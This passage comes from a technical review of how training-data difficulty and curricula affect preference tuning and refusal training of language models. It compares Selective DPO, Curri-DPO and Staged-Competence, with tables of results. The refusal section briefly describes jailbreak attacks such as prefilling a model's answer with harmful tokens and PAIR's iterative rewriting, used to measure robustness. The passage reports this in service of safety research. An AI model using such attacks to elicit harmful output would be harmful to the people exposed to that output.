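| Weak, easy data | 0.51 + 0.50 = 1.01 | 0.13 + 0.50 = 0.63 |
| Weak, hard data | 1.01 + 0.20 = 1.21 | 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 |
| Strong, easy data | 0.28 + 0.50 = 0.78 | 0.07 + 0.50 = 0.57 |
| Strong, hard data | 0.51 + 0.20 = 0.71 | 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.33 |

With 1,000 examples, the weak model has a lower total with easy data. With 16,000, it has a lower total with hard data, because the penalty for learning from hard data has shrunk while the mismatch between easy data and the hard test hasn't changed. The strong model does better with hard data at both sizes because it has to change less than the weak model to learn it. So the best difficulty rises with both the amount of data and the strength of the base model.

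The bound does not prove that real models behave this way. Liu and colleagues call their use of it "interpretive", because the mathematics does not imply that harder data moves a model further from its starting point. They argue only that it may, since a harder task can require more new information. The bound is also an upper limit on test loss, so a smaller bound for hard data does not guarantee a smaller loss. The totals of 1.01 and 1.21 in the table are uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

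Even if the explanation is right, difficulty affects the extrapolation term only by changing how similar the training data is to the test. Hard mathematics problems reduce the mismatch with a hard mathematics test, but they would increase it if the test were easy. For refusal, harder harmful requests might bring the training data closer to a test of sophisticated attacks but no closer to a test of harmless requests that look harmful. According to the bound, these two tests would call for different kinds of training examples.

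The training method can also change how much difficulty matters. Liu and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT that multiplies each token's gradient by the probability the model already gives that token. Unlike DPO, it favours tokens the model already predicts well. Dynamic fine-tuning was less sensitive to difficulty than SFT and did better when the problems were too hard for the amount of data. With enough data, ordinary SFT did better, because giving improbable tokens less weight also limits how much the model can learn from hard examples.

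## Strong and weak base models: preference training for helpfulness

In the synthetic experiment by Liu and colleagues, the stronger base model learned best from harder problems, but the experiment used SFT on arithmetic problems, whereas assistants learn much of their helpfulness from preference pairs. Several teams have sorted preference data by difficulty and trained models of different strengths on it. Most found that the hardest examples made models less helpful, and that stronger base models suffered less from them. But one team reported better results from the hardest tenth of the pairs than from a random tenth.

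### The cost of including the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. Their base models were Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had learned to hold a conversation through SFT but had no preference training. The preference pairs came from two public collections. UltraFeedback-binarized has about 61,000 pairs and some known labelling errors, and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k has about 7,000 cleaner pairs. They ranked the pairs by validation loss, which is high when a model trained on other pairs from the same collection does not favour the chosen answer.

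They then ran DPO on each model in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest pairs in random order (60% of Argilla or 50% of UltraFeedback). During training, the models answered the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM estimated how often their answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo. All four models did better with the easier pairs on both collections. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. The comparison slightly favoured training on all pairs in random order, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for that condition and reused it for the other two.

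Reversing the hardest pairs' labels did not prevent the decline. The team also tested two other explanations on Mistral-7B with the Argilla pairs. The first was that a model might forget what it learned from easy pairs when it moves to hard ones, if hard pairs are a different kind of data. The researchers mixed some randomly drawn pairs into every batch so that the model kept seeing both kinds, but the win rate still fell. The second was that the learning rate might be wrong for hard pairs, but neither raising nor lowering it reduced or delayed the decline.

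Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. The sample pairs in their appendix suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one imitates an excitable child, with giggling and bouncing. In the pairs near the point where performance began to fall, the labels are correct but the tasks are difficult. One task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

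Two of the three hardest pairs appear to have the wrong label. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation, and the rejected answer punctuates the line, while the chosen answer also adds a long travel description. In the other, the chosen answer gushes about the football World Cup in a childlike voice, and the rejected answer is "Yes". A model that has learned from other pairs to avoid the childlike voice will have a high loss on this pair, even if the question is simple. Validation loss is therefore high both for pairs that are too difficult for the model and for pairs that contradict the rest of the collection. A stronger model might learn the arithmetic, but training on a wrong label would not help it.

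### Stronger models can use more of the data

If a small model can't learn from the hardest pairs, a larger one should be able to use more of them. Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. They sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, measured the win rate at different shares of the data in ten runs per model, and fitted a parabola to the results. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. In a collection of 7,000 pairs, the largest model could use about 1,200 more than the smallest before its win rate began to fall. Pairs that were easy for a smaller model were usually easy for a larger one too, so the extra pairs were mostly ones that were hard for the smaller model.

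This is the most direct support for the prediction that the best difficulty rises with the strength of the base model. However, even the largest model did best without the hardest fifth, so the result doesn't show that strong models should train on hard pairs instead of easy ones. Using a larger share of the data also means more training, and larger models may tolerate more training before they get worse. The three percentages are estimates from fitted curves, for one model family scored by one automatic judge.

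In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models that differed in training rather than size. They measured the difficulty of prompts, not pairs. A model answered each UltraFeedback prompt ten times, a reward model scored the answers, and prompts with low average scores counted as hard. To create training pairs, the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and used the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. They ran DPO on the hardest quarter of the prompts, or on an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the results for easier prompts averaged over three random draws.

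| Base model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from the same pretrained 8-billion-parameter model. Tulu had only had SFT, while Llama had been through Meta's full instruction tuning. Tulu gained about twice as much from easier prompts as from hard ones, and Llama gained almost the same from both. Strength here is closer to what Kalyuga means by expertise, which is practice at the task, than to parameter count. Again, the strong model did no better with hard prompts than with easier ones, though it no longer did worse.

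Hard prompts might be less useful because a model's best answer to them is still poor. To test this on Tulu, Xiao and colleagues replaced the chosen answers to the hardest prompts with the best of 20 attempts, or with answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Neither improved on ordinary training with the full set, which reached 34.4%, and one version with the larger model's answers fell to 26.1%. The quality of the chosen answers is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although answers from another model differ in style from those Tulu would write.

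Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to isolate the effect of difficulty. They assumed access to an oracle reward model, whose scores count as the truth, and defined a pair as easy if its two answers had a large gap in score. With an oracle, mislabelling can't explain poor results from hard pairs. Easier pairs still gave better results, particularly for smaller base models, and the advantage remained when the researchers made the reward estimates noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

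The advantage held for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO. The GRPO result seems to contradict Pikus and colleagues, who found that the hardest problems worked best, but "easy" has almost opposite meanings in the two studies. Pikus and colleagues call a mathematics problem easy if the model nearly always solves it, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. In the preference study, an easy pair has a large reward gap, so it contains one good answer and one bad one, which gives GRPO the contrast it needs.

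Small gaps also make labels less reliable. Reward models and DPO both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers the first of two answers is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' true rewards. With a gap of 3, the rater picks the better answer 95% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, the figure is 62%, so more than a third of such pairs would have the worse answer labelled as chosen, even though the rater did nothing unusual. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, started from this model and showed that pairs with larger and more consistent gaps bring the loss measured on a dataset closer to its expected value. Filtering by the gap improved reward models in tests with three open models, and the conclusion also held for DPO. *Less is More*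 (2025) likewise selects pairs with large margins for DPO, and combines several reward models so that the errors of any one matter less.

### Selective DPO and its gains

Gao and colleagues turned their finding into a method called Selective DPO. It ranks the pairs by validation loss and runs DPO on only the easiest, in order from easy to hard. For UltraFeedback, it uses the easiest half.

Training the six models that provide the validation losses takes as much compute as three full DPO runs. The final run uses half the data, so the whole method takes about 3.5 times as much compute as ordinary DPO. The table compares the method with DPO and with WPO, a variant of DPO that gives pairs different weights.

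| Base model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | WPO | 23.7% | 24.4% | 16.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | WPO | 22.2% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

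The paper's headline gain of 9–16% is the percentage-point difference in raw win rate over DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer answers, which inflates this figure. Corrected for length, the gains are 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama. WPO comes within three points of Selective DPO on the length-controlled measure and within about one on Arena-Hard, so changing the loss can achieve most of what selecting examples does.

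*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* later retested Selective DPO, with less favourable results. It used the validation losses that Gao and colleagues had released, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% with DPO to 30.4% with Selective DPO, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. The length-controlled rate also fell on Mistral-7B, from 5.1% to 3.9%, but rose on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.4% to 3.1%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had extensive instruction tuning, it fell from 19.5% to 3.3%. A drop that large suggests that something went wrong in that run, and the team had a competing method to promote. Still, the reruns show that the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge and the set-up.

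The same paper's results support the finding that hard pairs are bad for DPO. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three levels of difficulty by the gap between the answers' ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each level. Performance declined steadily as the pairs got harder. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both answers less probable. If two answers share most of their wording, lowering the probability of the rejected one tends to lower that of the chosen one too.

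SFT doesn't have this problem, because it only raises the probability of the chosen answer. The researchers therefore used DPO for most pairs, then SFT for the 7,387 with the smallest gaps. This raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B to 14.4%, but its Arena-Hard score was lower than with DPO. Extending SFT to about half the pairs lowered the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%. So some of the harm from hard pairs may come from DPO rather than from the pairs, at least for the most closely matched answers.

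### The case for the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the reverse of Selective DPO. They took a Llama-3 model already trained with repeated rounds of DPO and used it to calculate the implicit reward gap of every preference pair. This gap, $g$, is the scaled margin from the DPO loss, with the Llama-3 model as the policy and its earlier SFT version as the reference model.

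They used DPO to train a different model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for each of four collections.

| Collection | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

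The smallest-gap pairs beat a random sample in all four comparisons, but only by about one point. That is less than the standard error of a single raw score, which is about 1.4 points with 805 prompts and a win rate near 18%. Four gains in the same direction are better evidence than one, although all four come from the same prompts and the same base model. A random tenth of the pairs also did about as well as the full collection, which suggests that the choice of pairs made little difference in this set-up.

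The results for reward models are stronger. A 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on the smallest-gap pairs in Skywork judged 77.9% of difficult chat comparisons correctly, compared with 64.3% after training on a random tenth and 68.9% after training on everything. It was slightly worse than the random-tenth model on reasoning. Hard pairs may therefore teach a model to judge close comparisons without making it much better at writing answers. There also seems to be a limit to how narrowly one can select for difficulty, because overall accuracy on SHP fell from 70.6% with the hardest 10% of pairs to 62.8% with the hardest 5%. Without a random 5% for comparison, it is unclear how much of that fall comes from difficulty and how much from having fewer pairs.

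The two teams score pairs with almost the same formula. Gao and colleagues use the validation loss $-\log\sigma(g)$, which is highest for the pairs with the smallest gap $g$. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a gap of −2 gives a loss of 2.13. If the same model did the scoring, Qi, Xu and Jin would train on exactly the pairs that Selective DPO discards first.

But the scoring models differ. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on half of the same collection, so the loss is high for any pair that conflicts with the rest of the collection, such as one in which the childlike answer is marked as better. Qi, Xu and Jin used a finished assistant, whose gap is small when it doesn't clearly favour either answer. A pair could be hard by one score and easy by the other. Swapping in a Gemma or Tulu assistant as the scorer hardly changed the reward models' accuracy, but nobody has tried both kinds of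 scorer on the same pairs with the same base model.

Label noise does not seem to be the main reason hard pairs do harm. Qi, Xu and Jin rank pairs by the signed value of the gap, not its absolute size, so pairs with a large negative gap come first, and many of these probably have reversed labels. If wrong labels were the main cause of the harm, the method should have failed on UltraFeedback, which has known errors, but it beat a random tenth of the data there by about as much as it did on other datasets.

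The studies also made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues removed the hardest half and compared the result with the full set, while Qi, Xu and Jin compared the hardest tenth with a random tenth. Neither compared the easiest tenth with the hardest. A small training set doesn't seem to explain the advantage of hard pairs, since *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also used small sets, of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and found that easy ones worked better. The base model doesn't explain it either, since Xiao and colleagues also trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts and got better results from easy pairs. The model's length-controlled win rate was 38.9% when they kept only the easiest 30%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30% and 34.4% for the full set. That advantage over a random sample is about five times as large as the one Qi, Xu and Jin found for hard pairs.

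Their theoretical argument is also incomplete. They point out that DPO gives more weight to pairs with small gaps, and infer that the model learns more from them. But the weight depends on the gap under the model being trained, so a pair with a small gap under another model won't necessarily produce a large update.

They do report beating a baseline that they call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. However, they describe it as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. Selective DPO doesn't work that way, so the comparison doesn't directly test one method against the other. For now, the evidence for easier pairs is stronger. The effects are larger, several teams found them using different scores, and they remained when Wibisono and colleagues ruled out labelling errors.

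### Small models and hard mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test because a program can check the answers. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (April 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on competition problems from the MATH dataset, using either all five difficulty levels or only the three easiest.

| Base model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 21.5% | 18.7% |
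| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the hardest problems reduced the accuracy of the two smaller models and made no difference to the largest. Even on the hardest test problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 14.9% right when it hadn't trained on problems that hard, compared with 12.5% when it had. The smaller size of the easy training set doesn't explain this, because a random sample of the same size from all five levels gave worse results than the full set. Length may have been part of the problem, since the two larger models often ran out of space before answering the hardest problems.

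Easier data was not always better for the weakest model. The researchers also trained the models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and tested them on the MATH problems with numerical answers. The 3-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on GSM8K (54.1%) than after training on all levels of MATH (51.2%), but the smallest model scored lower (16.3% versus 20.2%). The smallest model seems to have needed training on problems similar to the test, whereas the larger models could apply what they had learned from simpler ones.

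These findings are compatible with the large gains that Pikus and colleagues got from hard problems. Their hardest examples came from GSM8K, which counts as easy in this study, and their smallest model had 4 billion parameters. In both studies, models learned from problems they could sometimes solve.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models by SFT on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with either short solutions or long ones that included reflection and checking. Models with 32 billion parameters wrote both kinds. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

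| Base model | Long solutions | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | 13.7 |

In this experiment, unlike the preference experiments, small models did better with one kind of data and large models with the other. Llama models showed the same pattern, with the change occurring between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The better teacher also depended on model size. The smallest Qwen model did 3.5 points better when trained on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model than on those from a 72-billion-parameter one, while the 32-billion-parameter model did 6.5 points better with the larger teacher.

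This result does not necessarily contradict the prediction that weak models gain most from explained answers, because the short solutions also explain their steps. The long ones add reflection and changes of direction, which make them more complex as well as more supportive. In that respect, the result resembles the experiments in which novices learned more from simplified material. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone.

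As in the comparison of Tulu and Llama, previous training as well as size affected what a model could learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than the general model of the same size. Small models with no instruction tuning generally had more trouble than instruction-tuned ones.

### Selecting instruction data

Developers also select examples for the SFT stage, often by complexity, quality or variety. Difficulty-based methods typically favour examples on which a model has a high loss. Random selection is hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested various methods by choosing 10,000 examples from large, varied pools for Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. None consistently beat random samples by more than one percentage point, and most scored within the range of five random draws. Diddee and Ippolito (2024),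 in *Chasing Random*, found that popular strategies often lost their advantage when the dataset, budget or test changed, and that selecting the data could cost more than training on all of it. In pools of millions of examples, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many methods did worse than random selection. The exception was RDS, which selects examples for the similarity of their internal representations to those of the target tasks, not for difficulty. These comparisons cover selection methods in general, but they suggest that any claim about complexity should rest on a selected set that beats several random sets of the same size on more than one test.

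### Helpfulness beyond chat

Nearly all the preference experiments measure helpfulness by chat win rates, with a language model or reward model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 consists mostly of ordinary requests similar to those in the training data, so a higher score doesn't show that helpfulness carries over to unfamiliar kinds of request. Some teams also used the benchmark to choose how much data to keep. Xiao and colleagues tested several fractions of the data on AlpacaEval 2 and found that 30% worked best. With that subset, Tulu's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.5 points higher than with the full set, but its advantage on Arena-Hard was only 1.3 points.

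The nearest thing to an out-of-distribution test is in the appendix by Gao and colleagues, who gave their models six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These don't measure helpfulness directly, but they cover skills that chat prompts may rarely need. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% on GSM8K before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The score fell partly because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic marker rejected. Gao and colleagues also attribute the fall to the missing hard pairs, many of which involve mathematics. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6%. Averaged over the six tests, Selective DPO scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower than DPO on Mistral, Llama and Gemma, and slightly higher on Qwen.

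A developer who removes pairs that are hard for a model may therefore remove most of its training data in some subjects. Chat win rates could rise while the model becomes less helpful with calculations. To test this, researchers would have to train weak and strong models on easy and hard pairs from one domain, then measure how helpful they are in another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) addresses the change of domain, but the experiments by Gao, Xiao and Qi and their colleagues did not combine a change of domain with a comparison of easy and hard data.

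## Does training from easy to hard help?

Most of the preference experiments changed which pairs a model trained on, whereas a strict curriculum changes only the order of the pairs. The strongest evidence for curricula in alignment comes from refusal training, where a staged curriculum more than halved the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar requests. However, that method changed more than the order, which seems to explain less than half of the gain by itself.

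### Curricula before language models

Training a neural network is a search for parameters with a low loss. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, hypothesized that training from easy to hard, which they called a curriculum, speeds up the search and leads it to a better minimum. They compared it to continuation methods, which solve a simplified version of a problem and then gradually restore the original. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* later reported faster learning and better final accuracy in image recognition.

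Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image-recognition networks to find out when ordering examples by difficulty helps. Training began with a small pool of images, which grew according to one of 180 timetables. New images were added from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. The random order served as a control because it used the same growing pool but ignored difficulty. With a normal amount of training, all three orders did about equally well and none significantly beat ordinary training. The team compared the best timetable with the best of 180 sets of ordinary runs, because the best of 180 timetables would probably beat an average ordinary run by luck.

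Starting with easy images did help when training was very short, such as a single pass through the data, or when the researchers had scrambled some of the labels. But with 20% or 60% of the labels scrambled, the best schedules never used the images with scrambled labels, which is data selection rather than a curriculum. Alignment fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through data with some wrong labels, so the lack of benefit under normal training may not apply to it.

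*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) suggests why published results conflict. In some settings of its mathematical model, both easy-first and hard-first training beat random order. Hard-first training can help if the hard examples are so noisy that it is better to finish on clean ones. Curricula help only when a few relevant features are hidden among many irrelevant ones. Refusal may be such a task, since a harmful request can differ from a harmless one by a few words.

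### Curri-DPO and the moving reference

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to DPO in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. Their method, Curri-DPO, makes an easy, a medium and a hard pair from the ranked answers to each prompt and trains on them in three successive stages.

Curri-DPO also replaces the reference model after each stage with the model that the stage produced. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between the log-probabilities of a pair's chosen and rejected answers after stage $k$, with $\Delta_0$ for the base model. The scaled margin in stage $k$ is then

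$$m_k = \beta(\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the first stage raises $\Delta$ by 40 for some pair. Its margin is then 4 and its DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ only 0.018. Updating the reference resets the margin to 0 and the weight to 0.5. Adding up the three stages gives

$$\beta(\Delta_3 - \Delta_0) = m_1 + m_2 + m_3$$

If each of the three stages reaches a margin of 4, the total is 12. A model with a fixed reference would need a single margin of 12 to move as far, and at that margin the weight is about 0.000006. Updating the reference therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point, whatever the order of the data.

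Pattnaik and colleagues tested order and reference updates separately. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT, on three pairs from each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench and compared them with the SFT model's answers on the other tests.

| Training on all three pairs per prompt | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
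|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, fixed reference | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Easy to hard in one run, fixed reference | 7.04 | 74.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Easy to hard in three stages, fixed reference | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Easy to hard in three stages, updated reference | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Sorting the pairs within a single run lowered three of the four scores. Training in separate stages raised the three win rates, and updating the reference model raised all four scores. When the team repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and human ratings, updating the reference raised the WizardLM win rate from 68.0% to 81.8% but made no difference on Vicuna. Training Zephyr on the easiest pair alone gave 7.08 on MT-Bench and win rates of 93.2%, 83.4% and 82.9%, about as good as or better than every fixed-reference run in the table.

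Some evidence suggests that the order matters too. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu, with the stages reversed, so that the hardest pairs came first. Compared with the easy-to-hard order, its win rate fell from 80.6% to 75.6% on Vicuna, from 76.1% to 70.6% on WizardLM and from 69.4% to 66.1% on UltraFeedback. The reversed version did no better than ordinary DPO training on the easiest pair. The gaps are fairly small, and five points on Vicuna is four of its 80 questions, but the easy-to-hard order did better on all three tests.

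Reference updates can also help without a curriculum. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on UltraFeedback pairs in ordinary order and copied the current model into the reference every 32 steps. Compared with standard DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7% for a Llama-3-8B model that had only been through SFT. For the more fully trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 40.3% to 42.8%, and the Arena-Hard score did not improve. In separate tests on a smaller model, they varied $\beta$ to see whether a looser constraint would work as well. At the same distance from the starting model, the versions with an updated reference gave better answers, so the benefit did not come only from letting the model move further.

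Moving the reference also has risks. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a weak constraint helps a model favour better answers but produces extreme probabilities for particular tokens, which can make the model unstable. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort the model in one round, that model becomes the reference for the next, and the error can grow.

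Curri-DPO's safety results are limited. On prompts designed to get harmful answers, GPT-4 gave it a 69.0% win rate over the SFT model, compared with 59.4% for DPO trained on the easiest pair. But the win rate doesn't measure refusals. In one published example, the Curri-DPO model warned that the song lyrics a user had requested promoted self-harm, and then wrote them.

### How Staged-Competence works

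Kumar and colleagues designed Staged-Competence for refusal training. It keeps the three stages and the reference updates of Curri-DPO but also orders the pairs within each stage. They filtered out pairs with unsafe chosen answers or safe rejected ones, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840, and used about 7,400 of those for training.

The researchers sort the pairs by preference alignment margin, from highest (easy) to lowest (hard), and split them into three equal buckets of about 2,460 pairs each. High-margin pairs count as easy because the base model's answer is already close to the safe one.

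Each stage uses one bucket, but the model does not see the whole bucket at once. It trains on batches from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows until it includes them all. The share of the bucket in the pool at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

where $c_0$ is the starting share, set to 0.01. Platanios and colleagues had devised this schedule in 2019 for machine translation. The square root makes the pool grow quickly at first and then more slowly, which gives the model more time to absorb the harder examples. A stage lasts about 384 steps. At step 96, a quarter of the way through, the formula gives

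$$c = \sqrt{0.9999 \times 0.25 + 0.0001} \approx 0.50$$

so the pool contains the easiest half of the bucket, about 1,230 pairs. Halfway through the stage it contains 71%, and at the end 100%. The trained model then becomes the reference for the next stage, which starts again with the easiest pairs in the next bucket.

### Results on unfamiliar harmful requests

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training other developers had removed. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, updating only a small set of added parameters. The out-of-distribution tests were AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, three collections of harmful requests. Before training, the models answered between 73% and 94% of these requests harmfully. The table gives the share of harmful answers after training, averaged over the three collections.

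| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential (fixed easy-to-hard order) | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO (stages and reference updates) | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Square-root schedule in a single stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

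Staged-Competence had the lowest rate for every model on every collection. It also reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak methods to 20.9%, from 37.4% with standard DPO. One of these methods, prefilling, starts the model's answer with the first 20 tokens of a harmful one. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% after Staged-Competence. The smallest improvement was on Llama against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. That difference was within the variation between training runs.

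The test prompts were clearly different from the training prompts. A simple classifier could tell them apart with a score of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. On these, the share of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% on the more common kinds. On malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training data, it fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

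Staged-Competence produced 75% fewer harmful answers than standard DPO on rare kinds of harm and 73% fewer on common ones. The gain in percentage points was larger on rare kinds mainly because standard DPO had left more harmful answers there. Staged-Competence therefore doesn't seem to be especially good at reducing rare harms.

The models achieved this while refusing at most 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones, about as few as after standard DPO. Their accuracy on MMLU, a multi-subject exam of general knowledge, was 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO.

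### Order, repetition or distance?

The Sequential method is this study's cleanest test of order, because it uses the same pairs, the same number of steps and a fixed reference model. It reduced harmful answers by 4.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 for the full method. Qwen's 3.7-point reduction is small compared with the variation between standard DPO runs, but the reductions for Llama and Yi are more convincing.

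Most of the benefit came from the square-root schedule, particularly on Qwen. Adding the schedule to standard DPO reduced harmful answers by 9.6 points, and adding it to Curri-DPO reduced them by 9.1. Adding stages with reference updates reduced them by 4.5 points without the schedule and 4.0 points with it.

But the schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. Pairs that enter the pool early have more chances to appear in a batch, and they appear most often while the pool is small. Let $d$ be a pair's rank in its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let $s = t/T$ be the fraction of the stage completed. Because $c_0$ is tiny, the pool contains a share $\sqrt{s}$ of the bucket, so the pair enters when $s = d^2$. If the program draws evenly from the pool, as the published algorithm implies, the pair then appears $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as often as it would in ordinary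 training. Over the whole stage, its exposure relative to ordinary training is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d)$$

Each stage runs for the equivalent of five passes through its bucket, so the easiest pair appears about ten times, the middle pair five times, and a pair harder than 90% of the bucket once. The hardest tenth of the bucket gets 1% of the training. In the single-stage version of the schedule, the easiest third of all the pairs gets 56% of the training and the hardest third gets 11%.

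The schedule could therefore work partly by training the model more on easy pairs and less on hard ones, which would be a mild form of selection. To check this, a researcher could show the model each pair as often as the schedule does, but in random order. If harmful answers fell just as much, the order would not be the cause.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a run that starts with the hardest bucket, or one that updates the reference model between three randomly filled buckets. Gorbatovski and colleagues improved DPO with reference updates alone, so the run with random buckets would show whether the stages need any ordering. The closest evidence is the reversed Curri-DPO run on Tulu, which supports training on easy examples first but measured helpfulness rather than refusal.

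All five methods also used both easy and hard pairs, so the results don't show the effect of training only on hard pairs. The schedule gives no reason to expect that to work better.

### Deeper suppression of harmful answers

Safety training often changes only the first few tokens of an answer, so Kumar and colleagues checked how deep the effect of their method went. They took 200 unsafe answers from the held-out part of their dataset and measured how much training had reduced the log-probability of each token:

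$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

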